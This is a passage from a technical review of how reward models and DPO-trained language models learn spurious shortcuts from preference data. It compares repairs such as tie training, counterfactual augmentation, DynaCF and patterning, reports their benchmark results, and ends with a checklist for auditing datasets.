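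In the reversed test, this second network was right only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy barely changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy in the reversed test rose to about 70%, while accuracy under training conditions stayed about as high as before. Ties made little difference in small training sets, which had too few examples for the network to rank the options well with or without them.

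The researchers invented a task in which a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, read descriptions of two hotels and had to pick the better one for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and some amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes didn't matter: street number, floor, age of the building, year of renovation, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In the 5,000 training pairs, these seven correlated almost perfectly with quality, so better hotels had newer buildings and larger lobbies. The researchers ran DPO with and without ties and tested each model on three sets of 2,000 pairs.

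| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, little contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, strong contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The first row shows that the model had learned to use the seven attributes, since only their relation to quality changed between the tests. It still chose correctly in 64% of the reversed pairs, so the attributes usually didn't outweigh price and distance.

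The models with ties saw more data in total, which could have helped by itself. The middle row controls for this. Its ties also paired hotels of nearly equal quality and labelled them at random, but the seven attributes followed quality, so the two hotels looked much alike. Models trained on the same number of pairs, but with strongly contrasting ties, scored 10 points higher in the reversed test, so the contrast must account for that part of the gain.

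Even with ties, the model was still influenced by the seven attributes. It scored 92%, 83% and 87% in the three tests, whereas a model that ignored the attributes would have scored about the same in all three. Oddly, it did worse without a correlation than with a reversed one, and the linear theory doesn't explain why.

In a separate series with five random seeds, accuracy on reversed pairs rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half of the data. Just over half of that gain, 11.4 points, came from the first 10% of ties. The scores also varied less between seeds.

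This is good evidence that a small language model can learn a shortcut from preference pairs and that ties can weaken the shortcut. But the researchers planted the spurious attributes and wrote the formula for hotel quality, so they knew which attributes were spurious and could make hotels of equal quality. People working with real preference data don't know in advance which features are spurious and have no formula for quality.

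### Which ties to add

Training on a tie takes as much compute as training on any other pair, but a tie has no effect on average if the model already gives both responses the same implicit reward. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Selective Tie Learning* to pick a small number of ties that produce most of the effect.

They first train a model on the ordinary pairs alone. To make candidate ties, they take chosen responses and change only the spurious feature. They score every candidate with the trained model. Then they train a new model, from the original starting point, on the ordinary pairs and the best candidates.

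Scoring a tie by its margin $m$, the absolute difference in implicit reward between the two responses, takes little compute. Under a simplifying assumption about how the candidates vary, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m \tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a margin of 4 should help about 31 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. Another method, which takes more compute, is to estimate each tie's influence, meaning how much the model's overall reliance on the feature would change if the tie were added to the data. Influence accounts for how the other weights readjust, and can be used to identify ties that would make that reliance worse. In the linear model, the predicted influence had the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

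Moya and colleagues tested both methods on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with real text. For the second, they took pairs with exactly one safe response from a publicly available safety data set and inserted zero to eight blue diamond emojis into each response. The safe response was always the chosen one and nearly always had more diamonds. To make a tie, they removed all the diamonds from a safe response. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's implicit reward.

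| Ties added to 5,000 pairs | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, no correlation | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 candidates | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

When trained without ties, the model got 30.5% of the reversed hotel pairs right. Adding the 500 ties with the largest margins worked better than adding 750 random ones on both the hotel and emoji tasks. Scoring ties by influence takes more computation than scoring them by margin, but it worked only about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis.

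The tests in which building age and hotel quality were unrelated help show whether the shortcut was weakened or reversed. A model that had learned to prefer hotels with old buildings would also do well on reversed pairs, but that preference would only add noise in the uncorrelated tests. Scores rose on both, so the ties had weakened the shortcut rather than reversed it.

Even so, accuracy can overstate how well a model has dropped the shortcut. When the researchers continued training the biased model instead of training from scratch, adding all the hotel ties raised accuracy on data without the correlation from 73.4% to 86.9%. But the mean squared margin on new tie pairs, which should be near zero, rose from 27 to 33. Training from scratch lowered it to 0.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that both models had largely dropped the shortcut.

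Ties lower accuracy when the feature does predict the label. On emoji pairs like those in training, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6% with all the ties, because the model relied less on a clue that was still valid there.

The larger Qwen3-4B had the same problem in a single run. Without ties, it got only 12.7% of the reversed hotel pairs right. It got 27.2% right with 500 random ties and 62.6% right with the 500 ties that had the largest margins.

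### Repairs for a feature with a name

In all of these experiments, the developers could name the spurious feature and produce it at will. Several other repairs need the same knowledge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual augmentation to repair the reward models from their audit. They picked training pairs in which neither response had a given trait, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, leaving the chosen response unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones.

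On average, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with most human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The two failures follow from how counterfactual pairs work. The reward models already favored lists about as much as the raters did, and sycophancy less than the raters did, so there was no excess to remove. Training on ties pulls a trait's weight only as far as zero, but a counterfactual pair always puts the trait on the losing side, so it can keep pushing the weight below zero. Developers who use counterfactual pairs must know both the trait and how far the model's preference for it is from the right one.

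*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited responses only to test the reward model. Before training, fixed rules produce versions of each chosen response with plainer formatting, wording or tone but the same content. During training, the method repeatedly measures how much the reward model's margin changes when an edited version replaces the original. A pair's weight in the loss is 1 minus this change, with a further deduction if the edit makes the model prefer the rejected response. The weight never falls below 0.1. For example, if the margin drops from 1.0 to 0.4, the pair's weight is 0.4.

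On the RM-Bench pairs in which the incorrect response is more elaborate, a 4-billion-parameter reward model scored 41.3% after ordinary training and 50.0% when the method kept updating the weights on the training pairs. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, the score fell to 38.5%. A model that hasn't yet learned a shortcut can't be used to identify the pairs that would teach it, so weighting the pairs this early mostly discarded useful examples.

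Reweighting pairs with positive weights cannot help when a feature matches every label. In example A, the keyword matches the label in every pair, so changing the weights doesn't make it less predictive. Reweighting works only if the data already contains some counterexamples, while tie training and counterfactual augmentation add new ones.

Other methods alter the finished reward model and leave the data unchanged. Fein and colleagues (2026), whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, found preferences linked to length, uncertainty, position, sycophancy and the style of particular models in five reward models. They trained linear probes to detect these traits in a model's internal activity, then removed the directions the probes had found. This works only for traits that the network represents linearly. They tested it on pairs built to expose each bias, so their results aren't comparable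 with scores on RM-Bench. *SteerRM* works similarly on formatting and needs no retraining.

### Repairs without a named feature

Developers may not know which feature biases a model, or whether any does. *RRM* (2025), a method for training reward models, creates ties without requiring them to identify one. For a given prompt, it pairs up two answers to unrelated prompts and marks the comparison as a tie. Neither answers the question, so neither deserves a higher reward, though they usually differ in length, format and much else. The proofs about tie training don't cover such pairs. Responses on different subjects also differ in substance, and the tie label may teach the model to ignore some of those differences too.

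In a minimal edit, an editor corrects only the mistakes in a rejected response, and the result becomes the chosen response. In the log-linear model, any feature the editor leaves unchanged has a difference of zero and gains no weight from the pair. In the Clifton bridge example, replacing "Thomas Telford" with "Isambard Kingdom Brunel" leaves the length, the style and any mention of a year unchanged. The editor's habits remain a risk, because if corrections tend to add words or hedges, those additions will always be on the chosen side.

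The patterning method requires a benchmark that exposes the bias, but not a description of the feature. Wang and colleagues took a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and generated many slightly altered copies that still fitted the training data well. If the loss on a training pair and the loss on a group of benchmark pairs rise and fall together across the copies, giving that training pair more weight should improve the score on that group. The pair's susceptibility is an estimate of this effect. The researchers used RM-Bench to solve for weights that should raise the score when the incorrect response is more elaborate and lower it when the correct one is. They swapped the labels on the 5% of training pairs with negative weights and retrained the reward model.

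The next table compares the three methods that have RM-Bench results. It shows changes in percentage points, and the *SteerRM* figures are the ones Wang and colleagues quote.

| Method and reward model | Correct response more elaborate | Incorrect response more elaborate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +8.7 | +4.1 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
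| *SteerRM*, Tulu 3 8B | −5.5 | +10.3 | +1.6 |

These results confirm that the original models relied on style, since changing the weights of the pairs or suppressing formatting features changed the scores in the expected direction. They can't be used to rank the repairs, because the reward models and their training data differ. None of the repairs comes close to solving the problem. After patterning or DynaCF, the reward models still got only 50% to 57% of pairs right when the incorrect response was more elaborate.

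Patterning's results varied widely between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. In chat, final accuracy was 65.5% when the correct response was more elaborate and 65.9% when the incorrect one was, so style no longer made much difference. In programming, the gap between those two cases was still 44 points. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to compute the weights and to measure the result, which favours their method. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which they used to help choose the settings but not to compute the weights.

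Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. But the resulting weights also improved other models in the same family, by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, gained only 2.8 points. Because the weights transfer this well within a family, they probably reflect something about the data, not just one model's quirks.

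### When one shortcut replaces another

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another, because when several spurious features occur together, a model that can no longer use one can fit the labels with the others. Lamparth and colleagues named their paper, *Reward Bias Substitution*, after this danger.

In the log-linear model, breaking one feature's link to the label can shift all of its weight to another feature. Suppose a keyword and a heading always appear together, in exactly one response of every pair, and that response is chosen 80% of the time. Training from zero gives each feature a weight of 0.69, for a total of 1.39. Adding tied pairs that differ only in the keyword changes the best weights to zero for the keyword and 1.39 for the heading, however many ties there are. A test of the keyword alone would then show no bias, even though the model's probability of preferring a response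 with a heading over an otherwise equal one has risen from 67% to 80%.

One reply is to vary more features at once. If the ties also vary the heading, they reduce its weight too. This works even for features nobody has thought of, as long as the tied responses differ in them, so a varied collection of ties is safer than one built around a single suspected feature. But it is hard to know whether two very different responses are equally good. As Moya and colleagues acknowledge, developers have to estimate quality from noisy human judgements or imperfect reward models, and those may favour the features that the ties are meant to neutralise.

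The experiments on these repairs only partly answer the objection. In the hotel tasks, the ties varied all the planted attributes together, and the later version drew the remaining irrelevant details independently of quality. That left the model no correlated feature to switch to, so the good results don't show that tie training avoids substitution. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to testing this when they repaired several traits in the same reward model. Preferences for length, jargon and vagueness all improved, and general quality didn't suffer. DynaCF's gains on three benchmarks are also mildly reassuring, since a model that had swapped one shortcut for an equally bad one would be unlikely to improve on all three. A direct test would repair one feature and measure a correlated feature before and after.

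A repair can also remove something the model needs. Patterning reported this for harmless requests, where the correct response is a full answer and the incorrect one is often a brief refusal. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the correct response was also the more elaborate one, and from 92.2% to 75.4% when the two responses matched in style.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The reward model had learned from these pairs to prefer a real answer to a needless refusal. But because the chosen responses were also longer, the method had cut the pairs' average weight to 0.27 and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. When the researchers restored the weights to 1 and retrained the model, the 44-point loss shrank to 13 points, and the gain on pairs with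 a more elaborate incorrect response stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues avoided most of the damage by setting a separate target for each of five kinds of request instead of one target for all of them. Accuracy on the harmless requests then fell by only 1.7 points when the correct response was more elaborate. But the gain on pairs with a more elaborate incorrect response was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

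The definition from Lamparth and colleagues implies that a rule that treats length as spurious everywhere will sometimes penalize a response for being complete. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing results for each kind of request before and after a fix, as Wang and colleagues did.

### A short check for a data set

Developers can look for separating features before training. They can list the traits a program can detect, such as length, headings, bold text, dates, stock phrases and the first few words, and compute each trait's separation accuracy and share of ties. They should repeat this for each subject and each source of responses. If they know which model wrote each response, they should also check how well the model's identity predicts the label.

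The next step is to train a simple classifier on the surface traits alone, to catch traits that predict the label weakly on their own but better together. Its only input should be the differences in these traits between the two responses, and it should be tested on prompts that weren't in its training data. If it gets 85% of the labels right, a language model could also do so without using the content. Some traits may go with quality for good reasons, so a high score suggests a problem but doesn't prove one. A score near 50% doesn't rule one out, because the classifier can't find a trait that isn't on the list and can miss causal-spurious leakage.

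The last step is a reversed test. Developers should train a model on the data and then test it on new pairs in three versions: with the feature on the better response, on both or neither, and on the worse one. For a DPO-trained model, they would compare implicit rewards and count how often the feature appears in its answers. A large drop in accuracy from the first version to the last means the model uses the feature, and accuracy below 50% on the last means the model usually follows the feature when it conflicts with quality. A few hundred pairs per version are enough to detect gaps as large as those on RM-Bench, since with 400 pairs the standard error of each accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points.
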